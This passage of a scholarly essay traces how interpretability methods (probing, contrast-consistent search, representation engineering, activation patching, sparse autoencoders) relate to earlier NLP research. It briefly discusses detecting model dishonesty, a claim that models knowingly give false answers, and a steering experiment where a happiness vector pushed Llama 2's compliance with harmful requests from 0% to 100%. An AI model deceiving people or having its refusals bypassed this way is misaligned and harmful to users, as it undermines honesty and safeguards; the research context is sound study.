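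The results for parts of speech are convincing because random removal did much less damage. The results for dependency labels are weaker, because removing 738 of the 768 dimensions of BERT's activation vectors nearly destroyed the model's accuracy even when they were chosen at random. Elazar and colleagues also gave the removed labels back to the model as an extra input and retrained its output layer. For dependency labels, this restored accuracy only to 74%, so the projection must have removed other information too.

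They repeated the experiment with the word to be predicted hidden from BERT, as it is in training. Removing phrase boundaries now lowered BERT's accuracy by about one point, slightly more than removing random directions did. Removing dependency labels lowered accuracy exactly as much as removing random directions, which by their own criterion is no evidence that BERT uses the labels. Their method also removes only what a linear probe can find. The general lesson still holds, and Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues reached it separately in the same year, reporting that models encode linguistic properties that their task doesn't require.

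By 2022, the academic literature had warned that a probe might have learned the task by itself, and that the model might not use the information the probe found. Belinkov published a survey of probing and its shortcomings that year, so neither warning was hard to find.

### Contrast-consistent search

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) wanted to find out whether a model represents a statement as true even when its output is false. An ordinary probe needs labels, and people may not be able to label questions correctly when the questions are too hard for them. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), does not need labels.

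For each yes-or-no question, they write one statement that answers it with "Yes" and another that answers it with "No". They collect the model's activations for both. The "Yes" statements differ from the "No" statements in an uninteresting way, namely their last word, so the researchers subtract the average "Yes" activation from one group and the average "No" activation from the other. They then train a linear probe to assign each statement a probability of being true. Write $p^+$ for the probability of the "Yes" statement and $p^-$ for that of the "No" statement. In place of labels, training minimizes the average of this quantity over all the pairs:

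$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min\{p^+, p^-\}^2$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should if exactly one of the statements is true. A probe could satisfy it by outputting 0.5 every time. The second term prevents this by pushing one of the probabilities toward zero.

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, excluding one model that had been trained on most of the datasets. Asking the models directly, with a correction for their bias toward one answer, gave 67.2%. An ordinary probe trained on labels reached 83.7%, which Burns and colleagues treated as a ceiling. In another experiment, they began the prompt with questions that had been answered incorrectly. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model stayed above 82%.

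Casper thought the approach promising but objected to how the paper presented it. He wrote that it used the word "probe" without engaging with the probing literature in its related work or citations. He would have called the method "contrastive probing". He added that others had already trained probes without labels, and thought "self-supervised" a better word than "unsupervised" because the method needs pairs of true and false statements. The last point is mostly about terminology, since nobody has to know which statement in a pair is true. But it has some substance, because CCS finds two groups of answers without determining which group means "yes", and Burns and colleagues reported accuracy under whichever assignment made it higher.

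On the first test for rediscovery, the method matches ordinary probing except in its training objective, which is the paper's main contribution. It uses the same kind of activation data and a two-class linear probe. On the second test, a reader of the older literature would have expected a probe trained with labels to do well on these datasets, but would have had no particular reason to expect one trained without labels to get within 13 points of it. The paper does badly on the third test if Casper's description is right. One of its four authors, Dan Klein, is a longstanding NLP researcher, so outsiders' ignorance of the field can't by itself explain the omission.

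Burns and colleagues kept some of the older literature's precautions by using a small linear probe and comparing it with a supervised one. CCS is also much less exposed to Hewitt and Liang's worry, since it has no labels to memorize. But it has a related problem. If a probe assigns 1 to one statement in every pair and 0 to the other, both terms of the loss are zero, however the probe chooses between the statements. It might be tracking truth, what most people would answer, or something else that differs between the two statements.

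*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proves that the CCS objective does not single out knowledge, and reports controlled experiments in which CCS found other features. CCS also performed about as well as unsupervised methods that don't use the logic of true and false statements. Burns and colleagues had seen a sign of this when the main direction of variation in a slightly modified activation space often worked too. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that CCS implicitly assumes, sometimes wrongly, that truth is the most prominent difference left once the "Yes" and "No" difference is removed.

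Anyone who knew the probing debate well would have been quick to ask what else could produce the same score. But the debate had produced no control they could reuse. A control task replaces real labels with random ones, and CCS has no labels to replace, so later researchers had to work out the answer themselves.

### Representation engineering

Belinkov's complaint about missing work concerned *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023). The work he had in mind included direct precedents and better baselines. In the same post, he called the research important and said he was "excited to see" it. Saphra and Wiegreffe reprint the post without a reply from Zou and colleagues.

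Zou and colleagues contrast their approach with MI, which they think focuses too much on neurons and circuits. They start from whole activation vectors and look for concepts such as honesty. Their paper counts as MI only in the cultural sense, since its lead author worked at the Center for AI Safety, which is concerned with catastrophic risks from AI.

Zou and colleagues liken their basic method, linear artificial tomography (LAT), to a brain scan. They put texts that differ in some concept into a template that asks the model about the concept, for example how truthful a statement is, and collect the activation at the template's last token. They then take the differences between the activations of paired texts. The direction along which these differences vary most, their first principal component, is the "reading vector" $v$. Between 5 and 128 texts are typically enough to find it. To score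 a new text with activation $h$, they compute the dot product $h^\top v$.

They tried LAT on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Averaged over three sizes of Llama 2, the usual way of scoring the models' answers gave 32.3% accuracy, and a prompt asking the model to rate the truthfulness of each answer gave 47.2%. LAT reached between 56.8% and 60.7%, depending on the texts used to find the direction. LAT finds the direction without labels but uses a few to choose the best layer and to decide which end of the direction means "true".

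On the first test, LAT closely matches earlier work. Zou and colleagues list linear probing as one way to do the last step of LAT. The way they prefer resembles the method of a 2016 study of word vectors, in which Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues subtracted the vectors of pairs such as "she" and "he" and took the first principal component as a gender direction. Zou and colleagues cite that study for its finding that word vectors reflect gender bias, not for its method. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, nevertheless distinguishes representation engineering from probing because representation engineering compares contrasting inputs and looks at whole populations of neurons. But a linear probe also reads a whole activation vector, so the only difference left is the use of contrasting inputs, which Bolukbasi and colleagues already had in their word pairs.

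The results on the second test are more mixed. Someone who knew the older work could have guessed that a linear direction would separate true from false statements, but would have found it much harder to predict the effects of changing the activations. When Zou and colleagues added a happiness vector to the activations of a Llama 2 chat model, its compliance with harmful requests rose from 0% to 100%, while adding a sadness vector left it at 0%.

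The current version of the paper cites more work on probing than Belinkov's post suggests. It describes linear probes as a common tool and cites both his 2022 survey and Elazar and colleagues' work on amnesic probing, though the authors may have added some of this later. But a few sentences in a related work section don't address his complaint about baselines. The paper's main TruthfulQA comparison sets LAT against two ways of questioning the model and includes no ordinary supervised probe, so readers can't tell from it whether the new procedure is any better than the old one.

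Zou and colleagues took the warning about unused information seriously. They distinguish four kinds of experiment:

- **Correlation:** test whether a direction predicts a concept.
- **Manipulation:** strengthen or weaken the direction and see whether behavior changes.
- **Termination:** remove it and see whether performance drops.
- **Recovery:** remove the concept, put the direction back and see whether performance returns.

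Zou and colleagues accept that LAT by itself provides only correlational evidence, and they also ran many manipulation experiments. In one, they looked for a direction connected with reciting memorized text. Without intervention, a Llama 2 model completed 89.3% of famous quotations word for word. Subtracting the direction cut this to 47.6%. With the vector's numbers shuffled, the figure was still 85.4%, so the effect depended on the particular direction. Elazar and colleagues had used random directions for the same purpose. Subtracting the direction lowered accuracy at dating historical events only from 97.2% to 96.2%, which suggests that the change was fairly specific.

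They did fewer experiments of the other two kinds. Removing a concept also takes more than removing one direction. Zou and colleagues' projection operation deletes a single vector, but Elazar and colleagues had to delete at least 22 directions before linear probes stopped finding even a property with two values. *Refit the Probe* (2026) states in its full title that ablating a single direction is not a test of necessity.

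Zou and colleagues also go beyond their evidence when they conclude that the models' low TruthfulQA scores come largely from dishonesty, meaning that a model "knowingly" gives answers that conflict with its internal concept of truth. By their own classification, the evidence is correlational. It shows that activations contain information about which answer is correct, but Elazar and colleagues had shown that a model can contain information without using it. The low scores could therefore come from models failing to use the information rather than from dishonesty.

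### A board game inside a language model

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on records of the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and a player flips a line of the opponent's discs by placing a disc at one end when they already have one at the other. The network's only input was the sequence of moves, as tokens such as "A4", with no description of the rules or the board, and it had to predict a legal next move. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports that the synthetic dataset contains about 23.8 million games. Each move in those games was chosen at random from the legal ones, so the network had no strategy to imitate.

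Li and colleagues trained probes to predict from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly, and probes with a hidden layer did well. Hewitt and Liang's findings give reason to be suspicious of that pattern, because the larger probe might have learned to work out the board itself. Li and colleagues also probed a copy of the network with random weights for comparison. More importantly, they changed the activations until the probe's output was a different board, and the network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. A probe that had merely learned to work out the board itself could not have guided that edit.

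Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same network and found that a linear probe works after all if its labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move. Because the players alternate, a black disc is "mine" when Black is about to move and "yours" one move later. If the network stores ownership, a linear probe for black would have to reverse its reading of the same direction on every turn, which it can't do. Using the new labels, Nanda and colleagues could change a square from "mine" to "yours" by simple vector arithmetic, and the predicted moves changed accordingly.

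The probes are standard. Giulianelli and colleagues had also used a probe to change activations in 2018, though they were correcting the number of a sentence's subject. Most of the operations therefore match earlier NLP work, and both Othello papers call their tool a probe. The findings are newer, though related results existed. Shubham Toshniwal and colleagues reported in 2021 that language models could learn to make valid chess moves from game records, and Li and colleagues say such results partly inspired their work. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* notes that NLP researchers had also found that language models represent simple concepts such as color and direction. A careful reader of this work might have expected some trace of a board, but nothing in it implied that the network would organize the board by whose disc was on each square, and Li and colleagues had not guessed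 this either.

MI researchers also shared this work with academic NLP researchers. Nanda and colleagues presented their paper at BlackboxNLP, where people who knew the probing debate could review it.

The Othello studies also illustrate the difference between finding information in a model and showing that the model uses it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) describes smaller versions of the network. One with one layer and one attention head still chose legal moves about 95% of the time, and linear probes read the board from its first layer about as well as from the first layer of larger networks. But when the researchers edited the board in its activations, they found that the network did not use this information to choose its next move. A four-layer network did use it, a difference that probe scores from the first layer would not have revealed.

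## The case of causal mediation and activation patching

Activation patching became one of the most common MI methods for testing whether a model uses the information it contains. The technique had already appeared in two academic NLP papers in April 2020, before MI researchers had published anything on language models. If MI researchers reinvented an NLP method without giving credit, activation patching is a likely example.

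### Direct and indirect effects

One of the two papers took its method from causal mediation analysis, a branch of the statistics of cause and effect. In an example Judea Pearl gave in 2001, a drug causes headaches in some patients, who then take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The drug therefore affects a patient's health both directly and indirectly, through the aspirin, which is called the mediator.

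Write $Y(x, m)$ for the patient's health under treatment $x$ when the mediator has the value $m$, with $x = 1$ for taking the drug and $x = 0$ for not taking it. Write $M(x)$ for the amount of aspirin the patient takes under treatment $x$. Three effects can then be defined:

$$\text{total effect} = Y(1, M(1)) - Y(0, M(0))$$

$$\text{natural direct effect} = Y(1, M(0)) - Y(0, M(0))$$

$$\text{natural indirect effect} = Y(0, M(1)) - Y(0, M(0))$$

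The total effect compares taking the drug with not taking it. For the natural direct effect, the patient takes the drug but only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it. For the natural indirect effect, the patient doesn't take the drug but takes as much aspirin as the drug would have led them to take.

Doctors can't measure these effects in one patient, because they can't observe the same person both with and without the drug. Researchers studying a neural network don't have this problem, because they can run the network on the same sentence as often as they like and set any of its activations to any value.

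### Gender bias in GPT-2

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) treated the neurons and attention heads of language models as mediators to find out which ones were responsible for gender bias. They mainly studied OpenAI's GPT-2 models.

They measured bias by comparing the probabilities of two continuations. After "The nurse said that", one GPT-2 model gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" about 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the probabilities became 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. They expressed each effect relative to the original ratio, so the total effect of this change was $13.1/0.14 - 1 \approx 92.6$.

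To measure the indirect effect through a neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt but set the neuron to the value it takes when the prompt contains "man". If the ratio of "he" to "she" rises, the neuron transmits part of the effect of changing the word.

They did this for 2,873 prompts, made from 17 templates and 169 professions. The average total effect was about 112 in GPT-2 small and 225 in the largest model, but only 0.12 in a copy of GPT-2 small with random weights, so the bias must come from training. To study the attention heads, they used other sentences, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and swapped "she" for "he". Ten of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small together had the same indirect effect as all 144.

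This last result suggests that a few heads produce most of the effect, but it doesn't show that the other 134 have no effect. Vig and colleagues picked the ten heads partly by a greedy search, which adds whichever head raises the effect most, and found that many of the remaining heads reduced the effect. The match therefore depends partly on heads with opposing effects.

They also found that the direct and indirect effects added up to roughly the total effect. This surprised them because transformers are nonlinear and the definitions of these effects don't guarantee it.

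### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

The other paper from April 2020, *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* by Geiger, Richardson and Potts, tested whether a model follows a particular algorithm. They studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. If some children are holding flowers, they are holding plants. Adding "not" reverses the inference, so if they are not holding plants, they are not holding flowers. A short algorithm solves such examples by working out how the two words are related, then reversing the answer if the sentence contains "not".

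To find out whether BERT does the same, they used a method they called an interchange intervention. They ran BERT on one example but replaced the vector at one location with the vector BERT had computed there for a second example. If that location stores the relation between the two words, BERT's answer should flip when the two examples have opposite relations and stay the same otherwise.

They considered 36 locations, chose the most promising one, and ran about 7 million interchanges there, one for every pair among their 2,678 examples. A greedy search then found groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples within which BERT behaved as the algorithm predicts. If interchanges had random effects, the expected number of groups with more than 20 examples would be less than $10^{-8}$. But the largest group contained less than 4% of the examples. Larger groups may exist, since the search was not exhaustive,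 but the result is good evidence only that BERT follows the algorithm some of the time.

Geiger and colleagues used the same operation as Vig and colleagues did in their work on gender bias. Both groups ran a model on one input and replaced some of its activations with those from another input. Vig and colleagues measured how much the output changed, while Geiger and colleagues checked whether it changed as it would if the model followed a given algorithm.

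The 2020 paper described its method as "not yet formally grounded". *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) supplied the theory. It tests whether a simple causal model is an abstraction of a network, an idea adapted from work by Sander Beckers, Joseph Halpern and others. Its introductory example is a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network first computes $x + y$ at a location $L_1$ and then adds $z$. On the input (1, 2, 3), the network outputs 6. If the hypothesis is right, replacing the activation at $L_1$ with the one from the input (4, 5, 6) makes $L_1$ represent 4 + 5 = 9, so the network should output 9 + 3 = 12.

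In general, write $C$ for the simple model, $N$ for the network, and $S$ for the variable that $L_1$ supposedly stores. The test is whether

$$C^{S \leftarrow a'}(a) = N^{L_1 \leftarrow a'}(a)$$

for all inputs $a$ and $a'$. The left side is the simple model's output on $a$ when $S$ has its value from $a'$. The right side is the network's output on $a$ when $L_1$ has its activation from $a'$. If the two sides always agree for every intermediate variable, the simple model is an abstraction of the network.

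Trained networks rarely pass such a strict test, so Geiger and Lu's team looked for the largest set of examples on which the equation held. They compared a BERT model with an LSTM on a difficult inference dataset, where BERT was 88% accurate and the LSTM 46%. For almost every step of the algorithm that had generated the dataset, BERT followed the algorithm on a significant number of examples, while the LSTM did so on far fewer.

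They also ran probes on the same activations. The probes could decode one of the algorithm's variables at nearly every location tested, and correcting for selectivity made little difference, but interchanges had the predicted effect at only a few of those locations.

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) extends the theory to networks that match a simple model only approximately, using a measure called interchange intervention accuracy. It also covers interchanges of variables spread over many neurons, though researchers dispute how reliable these are. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) cautions that the map from a network's states to an algorithm's may be so entangled that it gives little insight into the network. Passing the test is therefore more informative when the map is simple.

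### How activation patching works

Activation patching, as MI researchers usually describe it, goes like this:

1. Run the model on a clean input, which it handles correctly, and save its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted input, in which something that determines the answer is different.
3. Run it on the corrupted input again, but replace one activation with its saved clean value. Let the model compute everything after that as usual.
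4. Measure how far the output has moved back toward the clean output.

A common measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. Suppose it is 3 on the clean input and −1 on the corrupted input. A researcher patches one head's clean activation into the corrupted run, and the logit difference becomes 1. The head has restored this share of the effect:

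$$\frac{1 - (-1)}{3 - (-1)} = \frac{2}{4} = 50\%$$

This is a calculation from causal mediation analysis. The corrupted input corresponds to "no drug", the clean input to "drug" and the head to the aspirin. The patched run gives $Y(0, M(1))$, because the input is corrupted but the head has the value it would have on the clean input. The numerator is the natural indirect effect and the denominator is the total effect. The calculation gives the indirect effect for one pair of inputs, and averaging over many pairs estimates the indirect effect for the kind of input they represent. Vig and colleagues divided by the original output instead of the total effect, which changes only the scale.

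The 50% doesn't mean that the head accounts for half of the effect. If two heads both carry the right answer and either is enough, patching either one into the corrupted run restores 100% of the effect, so the two shares add up to 200%. Patching in the other direction, by putting one head's corrupted activation into the clean run, would have no effect in this example because the other head would still supply the answer. This measures the total effect minus the natural direct effect, which equals the natural indirect effect only when the direct and indirect effects add up to the total. They roughly did for gender bias in GPT-2, but a researcher can't assume that they will elsewhere.

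### Causal tracing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used the technique to look for where a model stores facts. GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". The researchers corrupted such prompts by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject, here "The Space Needle". They then restored the clean activation at a single layer and token and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned. They called this causal tracing. The paper also introduced ROME, the method for editing facts.

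Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one activation vector at the subject's last token in layer 15 brought back 8.7 points, or nearly half. Restoring MLP outputs around that token brought back up to 6.6 points, but restoring attention outputs brought back only 1.6.

Meng and colleagues also tested whether the restored activations worked through the MLP layers above them. They repeated the experiment with those MLP layers frozen at their corrupted values, and restoring activations in the lowest layers then had no effect. Freezing the attention layers made no such difference. They described this as a test of path-specific effects, another idea from Pearl's 2001 paper. Finally, they changed the weights of one MLP layer to insert a false fact, and found that edits targeting the middle layers at the subject's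 last token carried over best to rephrased prompts.

Causal tracing is, at its core, the procedure Vig and colleagues used to study gender bias. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) calls it "essentially causal mediation analysis" applied to a transformer's internal states. The main differences are that Meng and colleagues used noise instead of a changed word and restored whole activation vectors. Their paper overclaims when it describes causal tracing as introducing paired interventions that allow explicit measurement of indirect effects. The combination of noise and restoration was new, but Vig and colleagues had already measured indirect effects explicitly.

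Causal tracing applied an existing method to a new question, how GPT-2 XL recalls facts, and showed that the model relies heavily on MLP layers at the last token of a subject's name. Earlier results on gender bias did not imply this. ROME also added a way to use the finding to edit facts in the model.

### The indirect-object circuit

Patching a head in an early layer changes everything that depends on it, so the result combines many routes through the model. Researchers who want to draw a circuit need to know which component affects which. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) developed path patching for this purpose in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, and one was also at the University of California, Berkeley.

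They studied sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right next word is "Mary". GPT-2 small gave a higher probability to the right name than to the repeated one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. For the second input, they replaced the names in the sentence with three unrelated ones, which removes the information needed for the task.

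To test whether one head directly affects another component, they first ran the model on both inputs and saved the activations. They then ran it on the original sentence, replacing the head's output with its value from the other input and freezing all other heads at their original values. They recorded what the receiving component got in this run, where only the direct route from the head had changed. Finally, they ran the model on the original sentence again with the recorded value inserted at the receiving component, let the rest of the model recompute, and measured the logit difference.

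They began with the heads that directly affect the output and worked backward. The circuit they found contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven classes. Some heads detect that a name has occurred twice. Others use this information to steer attention away from the repeated name, and the "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output. Induction heads had an unexpected role, helping to signal the position of the repeated name.

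Wang and colleagues used ordinary activation patching to find out what the middle group transmits. They patched in the group's outputs from sentences with different names or a different name order. The logit difference was close to

$$2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

where $p$ is 1 if the signal about the repeated name's position is the original one and −1 if it is reversed. The variable $t$ does the same for the signal about which name it is, and is 0 if that name is unrelated. Position therefore mattered more than the name itself. This is close to what Geiger and his co-authors had done, because it tests what information an activation carries and how the model uses it.

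The team then tested the circuit as a whole by setting every head outside it to its average activation on the sentences with three unrelated names. The circuit kept 87% of the original logit difference. In a harder test, the team disabled the same heads in the circuit and the full model to see whether the two still behaved alike. They did when the team disabled random heads or a whole class of heads. But a greedy search found sets of heads that made the two differ by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit is incomplete. It also leaves the role of the MLP layers largely unexplained, although the model could not do the task when the team disabled every one after the first.

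A complete circuit is hard to find partly because the model has backup heads. When the team disabled all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. This is a real case of the problem with two sufficient heads. Still other heads consistently worked against the right answer, much like the heads that reduced the indirect effect in the study of gender bias.

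If the model finds the answer by looking for a repeated name, as the circuit suggests, then repeating both names should confuse it. When an extra sentence repeated Mary's name, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. As a control, an extra sentence about John lowered the error rate to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit.

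Path patching reuses the replacement step from causal mediation analysis, and Meng and colleagues had already tried to isolate some paths by freezing MLP layers. Path patching mainly adds a systematic way to trace a chain of components back from the output. Readers of the 2020 papers could have expected a small number of heads to matter, but they could not have predicted the algorithm or the backup heads, so the results were largely new. Researchers still use the task, for example in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

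### Causal scrubbing

Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research published causal scrubbing on the Alignment Forum in December 2022. The method starts from a complete hypothesis about a model's computation. It simultaneously makes as many replacements as possible that should not matter if the hypothesis is correct, then measures how much of the model's performance remains.

The network that adds three numbers illustrates how this method compares with interchange interventions. Suppose again that $L_1$ stores $x + y$ and that another location, $L_2$, stores $z$. For the input (1, 2, 3), a researcher could take the activation at $L_1$ from the input (2, 1, 7), because 2 + 1 is also 3, and the activation at $L_2$ from (5, 0, 3), because $z$ is 3 there too. The network should still output 6. If $L_1$ also carries some information about $z$ that the network uses, the output may change, showing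 that the hypothesis is incomplete.

Both methods start from a hypothesis about a model's algorithm and replace activations with those from other inputs. Geiger and his co-authors focused mainly on replacements that should change the output in a particular way. Causal scrubbing uses replacements that should leave the output unchanged, and applies them throughout the model, including to the components that feed each location. Anyone who had read the 2021 paper could have anticipated causal scrubbing's aim and basic operation, though perhaps not the procedure for scrubbing a whole model. Of the three later methods, causal scrubbing has the closest precedent in academic work.

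### Who received credit

The 2020 and 2021 papers carefully credit earlier work. Vig and colleagues took their definitions from Pearl and discussed Giulianelli's 2018 intervention on an LSTM. Both of Geiger's papers cite Vig's, and the later one describes it as one of only two earlier works with a general method for intervening on a model's internals.

Later papers still gave much of this credit. Meng and colleagues named causal mediation analysis as their method on the first page and cited Vig's paper for it. Yonatan Belinkov co-wrote both papers, so Meng and colleagues probably knew of Vig's work from the start. The main text of Meng's paper cites neither of Geiger's papers, although both used the same operation.

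Wang and colleagues wrote that path patching generalizes the mediation analysis that Vig's paper had introduced to language models. They also cited Geiger's 2021 paper, though not the one from 2020, as an example of work in mechanistic interpretability (MI), alongside a paper by Mor Geva, and not as a source for patching. They thus credited academic NLP for their main technique and even counted academic NLP researchers as part of their own field, so the complaint that MI researchers ignored the older literature does not fit their influential paper.

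It fits causal scrubbing better, since its developers knew Geiger's work but left it out of a research publication. The omission is significant because that work was the closest precedent.

Tutorials can also omit earlier work. By Saphra and Wiegreffe's account, Nanda's 2022 guide credited activation patching to the ROME paper and not to the two papers from 2020. A tutorial doesn't claim a new result, so this omission didn't make anyone's research look more original than it was. But newcomers often learn a field's history from guides and may repeat their attributions in their own papers. Readers who followed the guide's reference to the ROME paper would have found Vig's name on the first page but not Geiger's in the main text, so the ROME paper's omission made the guide's harder to correct.

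MI researchers can lose credit too. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which OpenAI's GPT-5 attributes the indirect-object circuit to Anthropic, the best-known organization in MI, although people at Redwood Research and Berkeley did the work. A single answer from a language model is weak evidence of what researchers believe.

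## The case of superposition and sparse dictionaries

Patching a neuron can show that it affects a model's output, but a researcher also needs to know what the neuron represents. Often it has no single meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) mentions a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. MI researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Their main explanation is superposition, where a network represents more features than it has dimensions. They use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to separate the features.

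Casper objected that other researchers had long studied the same problem under the name "entanglement". Academic NLP researchers can also claim earlier work, since they were already breaking word vectors into sparse combinations of features in 2015.

### Three features in two dimensions

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the subject, explain superposition with three features in a plane. Each feature has a direction of length one, and the directions are 120° apart:

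$$w_1 = (1,\ 0), \quad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

The activation vector is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature:

$$h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + f_3 w_3$$

The next layer can read a feature by taking the dot product of $h$ with the feature's direction. Suppose only the first feature is active, with value 1. Then $h = w_1$, and the three dot products are 1, −½ and −½. The last two should be zero, but they aren't because the directions overlap. This error is called interference. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes it here and leaves the correct values 1, 0 and 0.

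The ReLU helps less when several features are active. If the first two have the value 1, the dot products are ½, ½ and −1, so the next layer receives both features at half their true value. If all three have the same value, the directions cancel and $h$ is zero, so the next layer receives the same input as when no features are active.

Superposition therefore works best with sparse features, which are rarely active and so rarely active together. Shi and colleagues calculate the benefit for two features that share a single dimension, with directions 1 and −1. Each feature is independently active with probability $p$, and has value 1 when active. With a ReLU, the network recovers both features correctly unless both are active, which gives an expected squared error of $2p^2$. If it stored only one feature and always output zero for the other, the error would be $p$. Sharing the dimension is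 therefore better whenever $p$ is below one half. For features that are active 1% of the time, the error is 0.0002 with sharing and 0.01 without it.

In this example, the best linear probe for either feature explains only half of its variance, however rare the features are, while a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly if they are rare enough. A poor score from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a feature is missing.

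### How a sparse autoencoder works

In these examples the directions are known. In a trained network they are not, and researchers train an SAE to estimate them from the network's activations. Bricken and colleagues used an SAE with two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a longer list of feature values:

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\left(W_e (x - b_d) + b_e\right)$$

The decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from those values:

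$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a vector of length one, the direction of feature $i$, and the full set of directions is called a dictionary. Training adjusts the directions, the encoder matrix $W_e$ and the offsets $b_d$ and $b_e$ to minimize

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

averaged over many activation vectors. The first term penalizes bad reconstructions. The second, called an L1 penalty, penalizes active features, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily. Because the dictionary usually has more directions than $x$ has dimensions, many combinations of features could produce the same $x$. The penalty favors combinations in which few features are active, which is what one would expect if the network's own features are sparse.

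Bricken and colleagues applied this to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and studied one dictionary of 4,096 features in detail. They also tried several classic dictionary learning methods, which search for the best sparse combination for each vector. They preferred the SAE because it could handle far more data, and because a stronger method might find features that the model itself cannot access, whereas an SAE's encoder is about as powerful as one of the model's own layers.

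### Sparse codes before MI

Researchers were debating how neurons jointly represent things long before language models existed. Suppose a network has to represent 16 items, one for each combination of four shapes and four colors. It could use one neuron for each item, or one for each shape and each color, which takes eight. A binary code needs only four, because $2^4 = 16$. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, borrow this example from a 1989 paper by Simon Thorpe and point out that people call both the eight-neuron and the four-neuron code "distributed". Only the four-neuron code resembles superposition, because it has fewer neurons than the eight features (four shapes and four colors).

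The mathematics is also older. In 1996, the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field described images as sparse combinations of patterns from a learned dictionary, a method called sparse coding. The related field of compressed sensing studies when one can recover a sparse vector from fewer measurements than it has entries.

NLP researchers applied these ideas to word vectors. In 2015, Manaal Faruqui and colleagues used sparse coding to convert existing word vectors into longer ones whose entries are mostly zero. They wanted vectors that people could interpret, and tested this with a word intrusion task. People see the words that score highest on a dimension, along with one that doesn't belong, and try to spot the intruder. If they can, the dimension probably has a coherent meaning. SPINE, a 2018 method by Anant Subramanian and colleagues, did the conversion with a sparse autoencoder.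 Saphra and Wiegreffe list SPINE among seven papers to show that sparse encoding has long been an interest in academic NLP.

In 2016, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues used sparse coding to study words with several meanings. The word "tie" can refer to clothing, a drawn game or the act of fastening something, but an ordinary set of word vectors has only one vector for it. Under a simplified model of how people produce text, they proved that this vector is approximately a weighted sum of one vector for each sense:

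$$v_{\text{tie}} \approx \alpha_1 v_{\text{clothing}} + \alpha_2 v_{\text{game}} + \alpha_3 v_{\text{fasten}}$$

The more common a word's sense is, the larger its weight in the word's vector. Arora and colleagues recovered the senses with a dictionary of about 2,000 directions, many more than the few hundred dimensions of the word vectors. They also described the senses as in superposition, years before MI researchers used the term.

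The closest precedent for SAEs on language models came in 2021, when Zeyu Yun and colleagues, including Olshausen, applied sparse dictionary learning to BERT's internal activations. Their title calls an activation vector a "linear superposition of transformer factors". Some of their factors picked out one sense of an ambiguous word, and others responded to sentence patterns. Academic researchers had also trained sparse autoencoders on word vectors by then.

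### New theory

*Zoom In*, the 2020 article on circuits in InceptionV1, coined the term "polysemantic neurons" and suggested superposition as an explanation for them. Its main evidence was a car detector in one layer. The next layer spread that detector's output over several neurons that mostly detected dogs. The network could evidently represent cars separately, so mixing them with dogs looked like a way to save neurons. The observation was striking, but it did not show when a network would mix features this way.

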